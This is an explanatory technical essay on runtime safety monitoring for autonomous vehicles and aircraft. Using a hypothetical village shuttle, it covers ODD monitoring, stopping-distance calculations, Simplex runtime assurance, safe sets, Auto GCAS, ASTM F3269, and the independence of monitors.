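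Under the definition, the component can do anything once an assumption fails. If a contract assumes good grip, a shuttle that slides on ice satisfies it whether it brakes or accelerates. A vague assumption is also hard to monitor. The quarry contract for travel assumes "no deviation in braking", which a computer can check only after someone decides how much braking force the hauler may lose before it counts as a deviation.

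*From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) explains that system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for hazards in how components interact, whereas traditional techniques such as fault tree analysis concentrate on component failures. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of the commands each controller gives and the feedback it receives. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or apply it for the wrong length of time. Finally, they work out scenarios that could lead to these dangerous cases.

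*STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) applies this analysis to a car's automatic emergency brake. In one scenario, the brake controller applies the brakes while a separate speed controller keeps the throttle open. The speed controller's program might be wrong, so one monitor checks that it releases the throttle whenever the brake status is active. The status message might arrive late, so another monitor checks the time between messages on the car's internal network. The brake controller might fail to update its status, so a third monitor checks that the status is active whenever the car decelerates sharply.

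The team then injected faults into a simulated car. When they corrupted the brake status, the gap to the object ahead shrank to 1.9 metres, below the safe minimum of 2.4. The monitor at the brake controller detected the fault well before then. The monitors at the speed controller and on the network missed it because the speed controller was responding correctly to a false status and the messages were arriving on time. In a second test, malicious messages delayed the distance data, and the network monitor raised the alarm much earlier than the one at the brake controller.

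STPA therefore helps engineers decide where to put a monitor as well as what it should check. The experiment is weaker evidence about unexpected faults, since the team injected faults from the same scenarios it had used to design the monitors. The results also provide little evidence on assumptions about the road. Gautham and colleagues point out that braking which is safe on a dry road may come too late on snow, but none of the three monitors for the throttle scenario measures the road surface.

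Engineers state some assumptions more precisely in formal verification, because a proof depends on them. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues, 2016) models a delivery robot in UPPAAL, a program that checks every possible behaviour of a model. It verifies that the robot never collides while moving, provided that no obstacle exceeds an assumed maximum speed. To check for danger, the robot adds its braking distance, the distance an obstacle could cover in the meantime, and a buffer. A runtime monitor compares the obstacles' actual speed with the assumed maximum, and the robot brakes if an obstacle exceeds it.

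The team tested the monitor in simulation, with the assumed maximum obstacle speed always set to 0.2 metres per second. They varied the obstacles' real maximum speed and the distance at which the robot reacted. With a suitable reaction distance, the robot stayed safe in a wider range of conditions than the proof covered. It still had collisions when obstacles were too fast, even with a large reaction distance, and when the reaction distance was too short, even though the speed assumption was true.

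This approach identifies the exact condition the proof depends on, but only within the model. The simulated robot drove in one lane, and the team translated the verified model into a program by hand, which could have introduced errors. If the real floor were slippery, a monitor that checks only obstacle speed would not detect it.

### A speed cap for wet roads

Suppose the town adds a faster shuttle on the main road to a neighbouring village. Passengers wear seat belts, so the vehicle can brake harder than the one in the town centre. It travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h), its computer takes half a second to react, and its sensors detect pedestrians at 40 metres. Its stopping distance is

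v·t + v²/(2a),

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. On a dry road the shuttle can brake at 6 m/s², so it needs 7.5 metres to react and about 19 to brake, or 26 metres in all. That leaves 14 metres to spare.

If rain halves the deceleration to 3 m/s², the braking distance doubles to 37.5 metres and the total stopping distance rises to 45 metres, which is longer than the shuttle's detection range. The shuttle would still be travelling at about 20 km/h when it reached a pedestrian first detected at 40 metres.

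The engineers can make the assumption true again by lowering the speed. They need the highest v for which the stopping distance is no more than 40 metres:

0.5v + v²/6 = 40, or v² + 3v − 240 = 0.

The positive solution is about 14 m/s, or 50 km/h. A reduction of only 1 m/s is enough because braking distance depends on the square of the speed.

*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes this kind of response as functional degradation: monitoring of the ODD detects an approaching limit and reduces what the vehicle does before normal operation becomes unsafe. Something also has to enforce the cap if the driving software asks for more speed, but first the shuttle must know when the cap applies. That requires information on several points:

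- Wheel sensors can measure speed, and timestamps on camera images and brake commands can show the reaction time.
- The available deceleration is harder to determine, because the shuttle cannot test its full braking power without braking hard. It can estimate grip from rain, road temperature, wheel slip and reports from vehicles ahead. It also needs to know the condition of its brakes. Zoox, an American robotaxi company, has a "robot monitor" meant to assess overall vehicle health, according to *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026).
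- The shuttle has to estimate its detection range in the current weather. It could record how far away it first recognises lamp posts at known positions, although a lamp post is easier to detect than a child in a dark coat.

The cap depends on detection range as well as grip. If the rain also cuts that range to 30 metres, the cap falls to 12 m/s. The calculation assumes the pedestrian is stationary. If the engineers allow for someone walking towards the shuttle at 1.5 m/s, as the robot study's formula does for moving obstacles, the cap for a 40-metre range is about 12.6 m/s.

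When an estimate is missing or out of date, the shuttle should assume a wet road, because if the road is actually dry, driving at the wet-road cap of 14 m/s instead of 15 adds only 24 seconds over 5 kilometres. The town could apply this cap all year, and would then no longer need a monitor to distinguish wet roads from dry ones. It would still need one to detect ice, because at a deceleration of 1 m/s², the shuttle would take 105 metres to stop from 14 m/s.

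### Why "light rain" is hard to measure

In the calculation, a wet road is a value of a. An ODD is more likely to contain a phrase such as "light rain", which engineers have to turn into something a vehicle can check. They usually begin by dividing the ODD into attributes. According to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), OpenODD, a format from the automotive standards association ASAM, groups these under scenery, environment and dynamic objects, and both people and computers can read it. Each attribute then needs a permitted range and a way to measure it.

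*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm et al., 2025) gives an example of automated trucks that drive between logistics centres. The ODD includes motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snowfall. To argue that a truck responds safely when it leaves the ODD, engineers have to show that it identifies the road type and snowfall correctly, that it recognises from these that it has left the ODD, and that this recognition triggers a manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition. The generic argument in the example lacks the last claim, and Loba and colleagues use the omission to show why such templates need correction.

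Another suggested SPI is how often the monitor itself fails to detect snowfall. If that rate is too high, the truck may keep driving in conditions it was not designed for. The manufacturer might then have to narrow the ODD or change the sensors.

A system can usually check from a map whether it is on a motorway, but rain is harder to check. If engineers define light rain as less than 2.5 millimetres per hour, a gauge can measure it, but whether the vehicle can stop in time depends on the water on the road and the drops on the sensors. The road may stay wet for an hour after the rain stops, and spray from a lorry can cover a camera during a drizzle. Rainfall that is harmless on a well-drained road could be dangerous on a worn one. "Light rain" is therefore an imperfect proxy for the two quantities in the calculation, grip and detection range.

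*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem for learned components. The limits of an ODD, such as weather or position, do not always match the limits of the data a learned component can handle. Engineers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions, so they should expect some mismatch.

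Sharp limits can also make a vehicle repeatedly leave and re-enter its ODD when it operates close to them. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) gives the examples of a 250-millisecond limit on communication delay and a 90% limit on humidity. Separate thresholds for applying and lifting a restriction would help. For example, the shuttle could apply its cap at 2.5 millimetres per hour and lift it only after ten minutes below 1.5, provided that the road had dried. Failing to detect an exit from the ODD is more serious, because the vehicle may still be able to drive but not to carry out the manoeuvre that would bring it to safety if a fault occurred.

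Runtime monitors also tend to give yes-or-no answers, but as *CUBICS* (2026) points out, it may be uncertain whether a situation counts as rain or night. A probability would be more useful to the shuttle. It could then slow down when there is even a 10% chance that the road is wet, since an unnecessary speed cap delays the trip by only seconds.

Even perfect ODD monitoring would not detect every failure of a learned component. Dario and colleagues distinguish it from out-of-distribution monitoring, which looks for inputs unlike the training data, and out-of-model-scope monitoring, which tries to detect inputs that the model will get wrong. An ODD monitor could stop the shuttle in thick fog. A person on stilts in clear daylight would be within the ODD but probably unlike anything in the training images. The model could also miss an ordinary pedestrian whom neither an ODD monitor nor an out-of-distribution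 monitor would flag. Dario and colleagues note that models sometimes handle unfamiliar inputs well and fail on familiar ones, so unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to error. They recommend combining all three and illustrate their framework with a system that detects runways during landing.

### Assumptions nobody wrote down

The stopping-distance formula has no term for the slope of the road. On a 5% descent, gravity reduces the available deceleration by about 0.5 m/s². On a wet road, the shuttle could then brake at only 2.5 m/s² and would need 46 metres to stop from its 14 m/s cap. It could not stop within 40 metres even if its monitors measured rain and detection range perfectly.

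None of the methods above is certain to reveal this. Like SPIs, they all depend on something people have written down, whether a safety argument, a contract, a control diagram or a mathematical model, and here nobody wrote down that the road is level.

Harel, Aßmann and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Methodical Discovery and Handling of Hidden Assumptions in Complex Systems*, explain that expert reviewers can miss such an omission because they tend to check whether the contents of a diagram are correct, and little in the diagram points to what is missing. For example, a specification for an autonomous vehicle that mentions lanes but not their width may imply that the same behaviour is safe in every lane. Harel and colleagues propose systematically comparing a system's documents with textbooks, regulations and accounts of past failures. They also note that every fixed number in a program rests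 on the assumption that one value applies wherever the program uses it. Either approach might have exposed the problem with the hill, since engineering texts on braking cover gradients, but both are less likely to help with a problem that nobody has met before.

Analysts can also search deliberately for defeaters, which *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) defines as factors, conditions or events that weaken or invalidate a safety claim. *Defeater Cards* (2026) provides a template for recording them, with fields for the underlying assumptions, the triggering event and the means of monitoring. The fields help analysts ask useful questions, but analysts still have to think of a defeater before they can fill in a card.

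Language models can suggest defeaters that analysts have overlooked. *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on claims from two safety cases, one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams and one for a small drone's battery. Of the 123 defeaters analysts had identified, the model fully matched more than half, partly matched over a third, and missed 17. It also proposed five plausible new ones for the drone, including repeated manoeuvres to avoid outside interference such as attacks by birds. However, it had difficulty with defeaters that questioned an implicit assumption. In one case, it missed the possibility that a 10 MHz signal was the wrong one to monitor.

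GPT-3.5 is far less capable than current models, so its failure rate is a poor guide to what they would miss. Even with a newer model, the same test could not measure how many assumptions both the analysts and the model had overlooked, because it compares the model's answers mainly with defeaters that people have already found. Such a tool is worth using to generate ideas for engineers to check, but a search that finds nothing new is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

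Some checks work even if nobody has named the assumption first. Out-of-distribution detection can flag an unfamiliar scene that nobody predicted. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that an AI system's model of its ODD is only approximate and covers parts of the ODD poorly. Detection could help in those parts. It would be less useful on the hill, where the camera images may look normal. An extra safety margin would work better there. With its speed capped at 12 m/s, the shuttle could stop on the wet slope in about 35 metres, even though nobody had considered gradients.

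The most useful remedy for the shuttle is probably to monitor the result as well as the assumptions. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy do this by counting missed pedestrians, since the count can rise for reasons no analyst predicted. The shuttle could compare the deceleration predicted for each brake command with the deceleration achieved. After a few days in service, the records would show that it consistently slows less than predicted on one stretch of road, and an engineer could discover the hill. This works only after the shuttle has driven the route, though, and gentle stops use so little of the available grip that they might reveal the slope but not the wet leaves on it.

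## How can an on-board monitor override an untrusted controller?

Lowering the village shuttle's speed limit on wet roads protects pedestrians only if something enforces the limit when the driving software commands a higher speed. Runtime assurance does this with a monitor that sits between the software and the vehicle's brakes, motor and steering, and can replace or modify a command before it takes effect. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, stress that the command can come from any source, including a neural network, a complicated planning program or a human pilot. They claim that the monitor is usually easier to verify than the controller it guards, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change that controller. If they are right, the shuttle's manufacturer could update its driving software every month without changing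 the core of the safety argument.

### The Simplex architecture

Most designs descend from Simplex, an architecture control engineers proposed in the late 1990s. It has a high-performance controller for normal operation, a backup controller simple enough to verify, and a decision rule that selects which one commands the vehicle. Lui Sha, one of its inventors, summarized the approach as using "simplicity to control complexity", as Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues recall in *ASTM F3269*.

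On the shuttle, the main controller would be the learned driving software, which steers around parked vans and slows gently for stops. The backup might only brake hard in its lane. It could never get a passenger to the village, but engineers can analyse everything it does. The decision rule is the difficult part, because it has to let the main controller work freely and still switch to the backup while it can help.

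### Safe sets and the moment to switch

Let the state x of the shuttle consist of its speed v and its distance d from a stationary pedestrian ahead. Hobbs and colleagues define a constraint set, C_A, which contains every state that breaks no safety rule at this moment, which here means every state in which the shuttle has not hit the pedestrian. If the shuttle is travelling at 14 m/s on a wet road, 10 metres from the pedestrian, its state is in C_A, but a collision is already inevitable because the shuttle needs almost 33 metres to stop.

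The monitor therefore needs a smaller set, the safe set C_S, which leaves out the states that lead to a collision whatever the backup does. Its defining property is forward invariance: under a given controller, a system that starts in the set never leaves it. In symbols, with C_S ⊆ C_A,

if x(t₀) ∈ C_S, then x(t) ∈ C_S for all t ≥ t₀.

For a backup that brakes at a constant deceleration a, the safe set consists of the states where

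h(d, v) = d − v²/(2a) ≥ 0.

The quantity h is the distance the shuttle would have to spare after an immediate full stop. While the backup controller is braking, the distance to the pedestrian and the remaining braking distance both shrink at v metres per second. So h stays constant, and if it was not negative when braking began, it will not become negative. The set of states where h is not negative depends on the backup controller as well as the road, and worn brakes shrink it.

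A monitor that switches to the backup only when danger is visible does so too late. Suppose it switches when the pedestrian is 5 metres away. Even if the backup works perfectly and the brakes respond instantly, the shuttle hits the pedestrian at 12.9 m/s (46 km/h), only about 1 m/s slower than before braking.

Hobbs and colleagues give a rule that avoids this. At each check, the monitor predicts the state that the main controller's command would produce by the next check. The command goes through if that state is in C_S; otherwise, the backup takes over. The backup keeps the vehicle in C_S, so the same reasoning applies at every later check. If the prediction model is accurate, a shuttle that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one, whatever its main controller commands.

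The trigger distance has to account for delays. At 14 m/s, the shuttle's stopping distance on a wet road is 39.7 metres, including half a second to react. If the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, a pedestrian may come into range just after a check, and the shuttle travels another 1.4 metres before the next one. This raises the trigger distance to 41.1 metres, beyond the sensors' 40-metre range, so the wet-road cap of 14 m/s is slightly too high. The engineers could lower the cap to 13.8 m/s, or run the monitor every 0.02 seconds, which adds only 0.3 metres and keeps the trigger distance just within range.

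### Computing the safe set in advance or simulating ahead

The shuttle's monitor is what Hobbs and colleagues call explicit, because engineers work out the safe set beforehand and the on-board computer only has to evaluate h. This is fast and easy to check, but it becomes impractical for systems with many variables. The safe sets that engineers can compute for such systems are often much smaller than the true ones, so the monitor intervenes unnecessarily.

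An implicit monitor simulates what would happen if the backup took over now, rather than storing the whole safe set. It accepts the current state if the simulated path stays in C_A and ends in a small "backup set" that engineers already know to be safe. For a ground vehicle, the backup set might be standing still in a suitable place. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so it might use a circling pattern clear of obstacles. On a bend lined with parked cars, where the straight-road formula no longer applies, the shuttle could simulate its braking path around the curve.

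Simulation also adapts to change more easily, because a new obstacle only alters the inputs. However, its errors grow with the length of the prediction. A full stop from 14 m/s takes almost five seconds at 3 m/s². If the real deceleration is only 2.7 m/s², the shuttle overshoots the predicted stopping point by 3.6 metres. The computer also checks the path only at separate instants, so it can miss a brief violation between them. Engineers can shorten the simulation by finding a larger backup set in advance, and most practical designs combine the two approaches in this way.

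Simplex requires the backup controller to be verified as a whole. Implicit monitors remove this requirement by checking each escape path the backup proposes. If the backup fails to find a new path, the vehicle follows the last one that passed the check. Safety therefore depends on the monitor and the accuracy of its simulation.

### Switching and filtering

Switching between two controllers can be rough, and control can flip back and forth near the boundary of the safe set. Engineers can reduce this chatter by latching the backup, so that it keeps control until a separate release condition is met, such as a complete stop. Latching does not soften each intervention for the passengers.

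Filters intervene more gently, by changing the command as little as safety allows. The usual form is an optimisation problem that the computer solves at every step:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over all u in U, subject to ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

Here u_des is the command that the main controller requests, and the solution u is the command that the vehicle receives. U is the set of commands the vehicle can physically carry out, so the filter cannot command more braking than the brakes can deliver. The expression ‖u − u_des‖² measures how far the filter's command is from the requested one. In the constraint, h is the safety margin as before, and ḣ is the rate at which the margin would change under the command u. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero, so the margin may shrink quickly when it is large but cannot shrink at the boundary.

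For the shuttle, u is acceleration and a is the full braking rate, 3 m/s². Let α(h) = 2h and ignore the reaction time. The constraint then reduces to

u ≤ a(2h/v − 1).

At 14 m/s and 50 metres from the pedestrian, the right-hand side is positive, so a command to hold the speed passes unchanged. At 36 metres, h is 3.3 metres and the filter requires braking at 1.6 m/s², about half the maximum. If the main controller is already braking at 2 m/s², the filter does nothing. When h reaches zero, only full braking satisfies the constraint. A factor larger than 2 would make the intervention later and more abrupt.

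Hobbs and colleagues simulated both methods, each in an explicit and an implicit version, on a vehicle whose main controller kept accelerating towards an obstacle. All four versions allowed the vehicle to use a similar range of states. The filters intervened earlier and more smoothly, but they need more computation and a safe set from which an acceptable command always exists. Such a set is hard to find for a complicated vehicle. Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping a backup controller for when the optimisation has no solution.

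The same idea of minimal change works on whole plans. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) places a checker between the planning and control modules of Apollo, an open-source driving system. Engineers write traffic rules, such as the Chinese rule on red lights, in a formal language that can express timing. In one example, the plan would put the car 0.75 metres past the stop line, moving at 3.9 m/s, eight seconds from now, when the light is red. The checker calculates how close a plan comes to breaking a rule, then adjusts whichever quantity, such as speed, most improves compliance for the least change. In scenarios known to provoke violations, Apollo broke the rules significantly less often with the checker. But the checker may fail to repair a plan and has no forward invariant set behind it, so it does not guarantee compliance.

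### Auto GCAS

The clearest evidence that runtime assurance works in service comes from fighter aircraft. The US Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16s in autumn 2014. In this system, the human pilot is the main controller. Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital terrain map, adding a buffer. If the path would meet the ground, the system takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It releases control once the aircraft will clear the terrain.

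In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the instructor's third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The rescue shows that the design can work outside a test programme, but one case is not enough to estimate how often the system would miss a collision or intervene unnecessarily.

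The designers of the collision avoidance system paid unusual attention to false alarms. Their requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot predicted that a single unnecessary pull-up would make pilots switch the system off, leaving them unprotected. The system also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, when a sudden climb could cause an accident.

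To find out how long the system could wait before intervening, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They derived from this a limit of 1.5 seconds, measured back from the last moment at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. An alert pilot would already have acted before that window, so an intervention inside it doesn't count as a nuisance, and the backup still has time to succeed. The window is the practical counterpart of the boundary of C_S.

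Using a single fixed manoeuvre also helped, because engineers can verify it thoroughly and pilots recognise it from their training, although an optimised escape path might sometimes save more height.

### ASTM F3269 and the certification of drones

Auto GCAS guards a pilot whom the air force has already qualified, but the manufacturer of a drone with learned flight software may be unable to produce the evidence that aviation standards require for that software. ASTM International's standard F3269 offers an alternative. Its first edition appeared in 2017, and Hobbs and colleagues note that the second allows for filters as well as switches.

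The standard calls the untrusted part the complex function. The manufacturer surrounds it with a safety monitor, one or more recovery functions, a switch, and an input manager that checks incoming data before the other parts use them. The monitor can examine the complex function's output directly or observe only the aircraft's behavior.

The monitor, switch and recovery function must provide the assurance that the complex function lacks. Nagarajan and colleagues, who include members of the standard's working group, explain that the manufacturer first determines what level of assurance the complex function would normally need. The parts that bound it must then meet the same level. If a failure of the flight software could be catastrophic, all three parts need the most rigorous development that aviation standards define. This takes less work than it would for the complex function because these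 parts are simpler.

F3269 also requires that, at every operating point of the complex function, a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. Suppose a delivery drone's only recovery function is a parachute that needs 30 metres of height to open. Below 30 metres, the drone has no usable recovery function. The manufacturer can add one, such as a simple controlled landing, or forbid the complex function to operate below that height. The rule lets a certification authority examine point by point whether the state stays in C_S. The authority still decides whether to accept the result, and the applicant must agree with the authority on what system the argument covers.

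Recovery functions can conflict, for example when a drone is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area at the same time. Hobbs and colleagues describe a NASA design that deals with the most critical threat first, as a pilot would, so the drone may cross the boundary while it climbs. An integrated design could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both threats, but it would take much more money and time.

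### From test track to traffic

Road vehicles have less room to escape than aircraft do. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes a runtime monitor built for a parcel van that drives itself to meet the delivery worker. The monitor calculates a zone around the van from its speed and steering angle, uses lidar to detect obstacles inside it, and separately measures the sharpness of the camera images. If an obstacle enters the zone or a camera image is too blurred, the van makes an emergency stop, and only a human safety driver, on board or remote, can release it.

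The team drove a full-size vehicle at about 5 to 20 km/h towards a stationary obstacle on a track in Braunschweig, and it stopped at least 1 metre short. After the team added software to filter out false lidar points, the vehicle also completed several laps without an unnecessary stop. These results show that the design is feasible, but they do not independently measure its performance, because the team adjusted the zone and the lidar detector during the trials until the vehicle stopped where it should. The trials included no moving obstacles. More aggressive filtering of false points is more likely to remove a real object.

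A safety cage that stops the car for everything nearby is safe but of little use on a narrow street. The problem is severe in Perception Simplex, an earlier design in which a simple lidar detector backs up a learned one. The simple detector is proven to detect any obstacle whose height y and distance x satisfy y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This guarantee is used to derive a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the detector has no information about lanes, so a vehicle parked beside the road can trigger the same full stop as one in the car's path.

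*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces these stops by letting the two layers exchange information. The safety layer alerts the learned planner to an obstacle the planner has missed so it can replan, then checks the new plan and brakes if that plan is still unsafe. More controversially, the safety layer also uses the learned system's estimate of where the lanes are, and for an obstacle in an adjacent lane it releases the throttle instead of braking.

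Safety standards generally keep unverified information out of the safety layer, so Bansal and colleagues work out when its use is acceptable. Under their proof, the safety layer can use a learned function's output if no information flows in either direction between that function and the learned obstacle detector. The layer cannot use anything the detector depends on, such as a shared preprocessing step, because one error there could make both layers miss an obstacle.

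Lane sharing was tested in simulations where the learned system was made to miss a stationary obstacle, with ten runs for each combination of design and scenario. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the learned system alone collided every time, while both Simplex designs always stopped. When it was in a neighbouring lane, nobody collided, but Perception Simplex completed 10% of its journeys, against 70% for Synergistic Simplex. The learned system alone finished in about 10.5 seconds, and Synergistic Simplex took about 15. A separate simulation of the replanning link, with different planning software, completed 29 of 39 journeys past an obstacle in the lane. The lane-sharing and replanning links have not yet run together in one vehicle.

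The proof covers only faults in obstacle detection. If lane detection fails as well, the car may ignore a pedestrian whom it has wrongly placed in the next lane, whereas Perception Simplex would have braked. This added risk can be substantial, although Bansal and colleagues call it marginal. In their formula, f₁ is the chance that a lane fault causes a system failure directly, f₂ is the chance that a missed obstacle does so, and f₃ is the chance that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. When both functions are faulty, the probability of failure is f₁ for Perception Simplex and f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) for the new design. With illustrative values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, it rises from 20% to 56%. A double fault may be rare, but both functions use the same sensor data, so low sun or heavy rain could impair them together even if a diagram of information flow shows them as independent.

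### Safe at every moment and still in trouble

A monitor of this kind would accept a collision-free journey that cannot be completed. For example, the shuttle's software might choose a long detour around roadworks that is safe to drive but will drain the battery, stranding passengers on the main road after dark. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a monitor that also checks whether the vehicle can finish its journey. Each command must keep the vehicle within limits on distance, time to collision and road position. It must also leave the vehicle able to pass its required checkpoints, keep out of restricted areas and reach its goal on the remaining fuel. The monitor simulates the command a few steps ahead and substitutes a cautious fallback if either condition fails.

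Tsai and Hariri injected faulty commands into 108 simulated journeys for each method. Without runtime assurance, 44% of journeys succeeded. A conventional Simplex monitor also achieved 44%, and detected none of the faults that made a journey infeasible, which it was not designed to detect. The new monitor raised the success rate to 73% and cut the rate of intrusions into restricted areas from 31% to 15%. The success rate rose from 52% when the monitor looked one step ahead to 72% when it looked four steps ahead. In journeys without faults, however, the four-step monitor rejected about 8% of feasible commands.

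In a smaller test, a learned planner trained for a different task replaced the rule-based one. With the monitor, success rose from 28% to 75% over 36 journeys, which supports the claim that such a monitor can guard very different kinds of controller.

In all 30 unsuccessful journeys with the new monitor, the fallback took over but was not enough to prevent failure. Dense traffic contributed to 21 of them, and 24 involved a failure of ordinary driving safety, not just lateness or leaving the route. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the main limit is what the fallback can do. The results mostly support them, though in 9 of the 30 cases the monitor detected the problem late or not at all. A monitor that accounts for fuel, maps and future traffic is more useful than one that calculates a braking distance, but it is also much harder to verify, which conflicts with the original idea of Simplex.

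### Does the main controller need less assurance?

The mathematics supports the claim as long as a safe backup exists from every state the vehicle can reach and the monitor can correctly identify the vehicle's current state. Both conditions are easier to meet when flying over the Arizona desert than when driving on the road to the village.

An F-16 that pulls up usually climbs into empty sky, but a shuttle that stops in its lane is safe only if the driver behind it stops too. Other people can also take the shuttle out of its safe set when its controller has made no mistake. If a pedestrian steps from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead on a wet road, no backup can stop a shuttle travelling at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) in time. To guarantee a stop within 10 metres, counting the reaction time and the monitor's period, the shuttle would have to pass every parked van at about 22 km/h. That speed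 may be sensible beside a school, but on the whole route it would make the faster service pointless. Bansal and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that obstacles are stationary. They note that their guarantee still holds for a vehicle moving away from the car, as on a motorway, but they leave crossing traffic as an open problem.

Perception is the other difficulty. Auto GCAS compares its path with a stored map of terrain that does not move, but the shuttle's monitor has to detect a person, and if it gets x wrong, calculating h perfectly will not protect them. The simple lidar detector works well for tall obstacles. For low ones, such as a person lying in the road, the condition y ≥ kx + b may not hold until the car is close, so engineers must either accept a lower speed or exclude that person from the guarantee. Bansal and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both assume that the sensors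 supply correct data. This is a fair way to isolate the method being studied, but a manufacturer cannot assume it in a safety case.

A monitor need not be perfect, because it only has to catch the main controller's errors. But because the monitor can fail, the quality of the main controller still matters. A poor controller triggers the backup more often, and each time the monitor or the backup could fail, so the safety of the whole system depends on how dependable the monitor is. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

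The claim is strongest where engineers can arrange the surroundings, or restrict the vehicle, so that the backup always works. Suppose the village road crosses a railway. The shuttle's backup is to stop, but stopping on the tracks is the most dangerous thing it could do, so the backup has a gap there under the coverage rule in F3269. The engineers could add a second recovery function that drives the shuttle clear, or have the monitor hold the shuttle at the line until there is room for its full length on the far side and enough time to cross before a train arrives. The driving software could then be replaced without revisiting this part of the argument, but someone would have to show that the monitor can detect whether the far side is clear.

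## How dependable must the monitor be?

If the monitor at the railway crossing wrongly reports that the far side is clear, the shuttle may stop on the tracks. If it wrongly reports an obstruction, the shuttle waits at the line while traffic builds up behind it. The severity of either error depends on what the monitor's output can make the vehicle do.

### Observing and acting

An observing monitor only records or reports a condition, while an acting monitor changes what the vehicle does, for example by lowering its speed limit or applying the brakes. The shuttle's engineers could run their far-side detector in observing mode for a month and compare its output with video, and a false alarm would take up a few minutes of their time. Once the same software can hold the shuttle at the line, it performs a safety function, and the integrity requirements in the standards apply to it and to its sensor,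 power supply and connection to the brakes.

An observing monitor can matter just as much if the safety case relies on somebody responding to it. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in February 2005. A fault had kept the fuel control computer's commands from reaching the pumps, so the tanks feeding those engines ran dry while other tanks held plenty of fuel. An independent unit measured the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both fuel control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers may have added that condition to avoid false alarms.

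Detection alone does not prevent harm. *R-BED* (2026) separates the probability of detecting a failure, the probability of then intervening in time, and the probability that a timely intervention contains the harm. If these were 99%, 95% and 90% for the shuttle, its monitor would contain the harm from only about 85% of failures. In the calculations below, a "miss" therefore means a breakdown anywhere in the chain from sensor to brakes.

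A monitor that intervenes also needs something safe to switch to. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (2022) describes a common pattern in which the monitor cross-checks the main component and shuts it down when the check fails, so the output stops. That may be fine for a heater, but a shuttle travelling at 14 m/s still needs a working component to apply the brakes.

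### Dividing the integrity requirement

A monitor lets engineers split one demanding requirement between two components, which ISO 26262 calls decomposition. They can replace a requirement at ASIL D, the highest level, with two at ASIL B. Or they can assign the full ASIL D to the monitor and develop the main controller under ordinary quality management, which suits learned driving software. ISO 26262 permits either split only if the components are sufficiently independent, meaning that a failure of one must not cause the other to fail and no single cause may disable both.

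A short calculation shows why. Suppose the driving software issues an unsafe command once in 10,000 hours (10⁻⁴ per hour), and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of them. If the misses are independent of whatever made the software fail, unsafe commands get through at a rate of

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per hour,

or once in a million hours. Now suppose that a tenth of the software's failures also blind the monitor, perhaps because both use a camera that faces a low sun. The monitor stops none of those, and still misses 1 in 100 of the rest:

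10⁻⁴ × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 1.09 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

Unsafe commands get through eleven times as often. For a fleet of 1,000 shuttles in continuous service, the average time between such failures falls from six weeks to less than four days.

| Misses when nothing blinds the monitor | Software failures that also blind the monitor | Unsafe commands that get through, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
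| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 10.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 10.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

If a tenth of failures are shared, a monitor that misses a tenth as many of the remaining commands improves the result by only 7%. Reducing the shared failures to 1 in 100 instead makes the result more than five times better. The shuttle's manufacturer would therefore gain more from a separate sensor than from a better algorithm on the same camera.

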